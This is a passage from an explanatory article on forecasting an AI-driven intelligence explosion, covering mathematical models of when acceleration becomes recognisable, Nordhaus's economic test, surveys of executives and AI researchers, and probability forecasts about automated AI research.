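|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 1.7 times | 6.6 months | 16.7 months |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 2.9 times | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 8.7 times | 17 months | 19 months |

The formula is only approximate for a number as small as eight, but the size of the improvements clearly makes a large difference to how early an observer can recognise the acceleration. Someone who sees many small improvements can recognise it while most of it is still to come, whereas someone who sees only occasional large ones, such as major new AI models, may recognise it about two months before the mathematical model breaks down.

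Real observers don't know the starting rate, and they have to decide what counts as an improvement. Li and colleagues give the example of 722 mathematical manuscripts, generated by an AI model, that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. The 722 manuscripts formed 372 families of related results, so someone counting new ideas would get nearly twice as many by counting manuscripts instead of families.

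In the model, the typical error in a forecast of the date is a constant fraction of the time remaining, whether that is a year or a week. The fraction is 37% if each improvement doubles A and 14% if each improvement raises A by 10%. The observer is never certain of the date, because the remaining time always depends mostly on the next few improvements, which arrive at random.

Even perfect data could show only that growth had accelerated over some range, not that it was singular, because Ord's blow-up condition covers every level of A up to infinity.

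### Economic data and researchers' expectations

In a 2021 study, William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics instead of AI benchmarks. He reasoned that if computers can easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should raise capital's share of income, and productivity growth should accelerate. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated, so he concluded that a singularity was not near.

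His data predate today's AI, but newer evidence so far supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Such tests can help detect an economic explosion, but they would probably detect one in AI research late, because other firms adopt new models more slowly than AI companies do.

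In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about unreleased models but also have more reason to believe in their products. The interviews took place before most of the speed-up that METR measured.

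Numerical forecasts from that time look cautious now. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median chance of 20% that progress in effective computing power (chips and software combined) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among experienced forecasters was 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Even if that happens, progress would then accelerate only if the returns to research were high enough.
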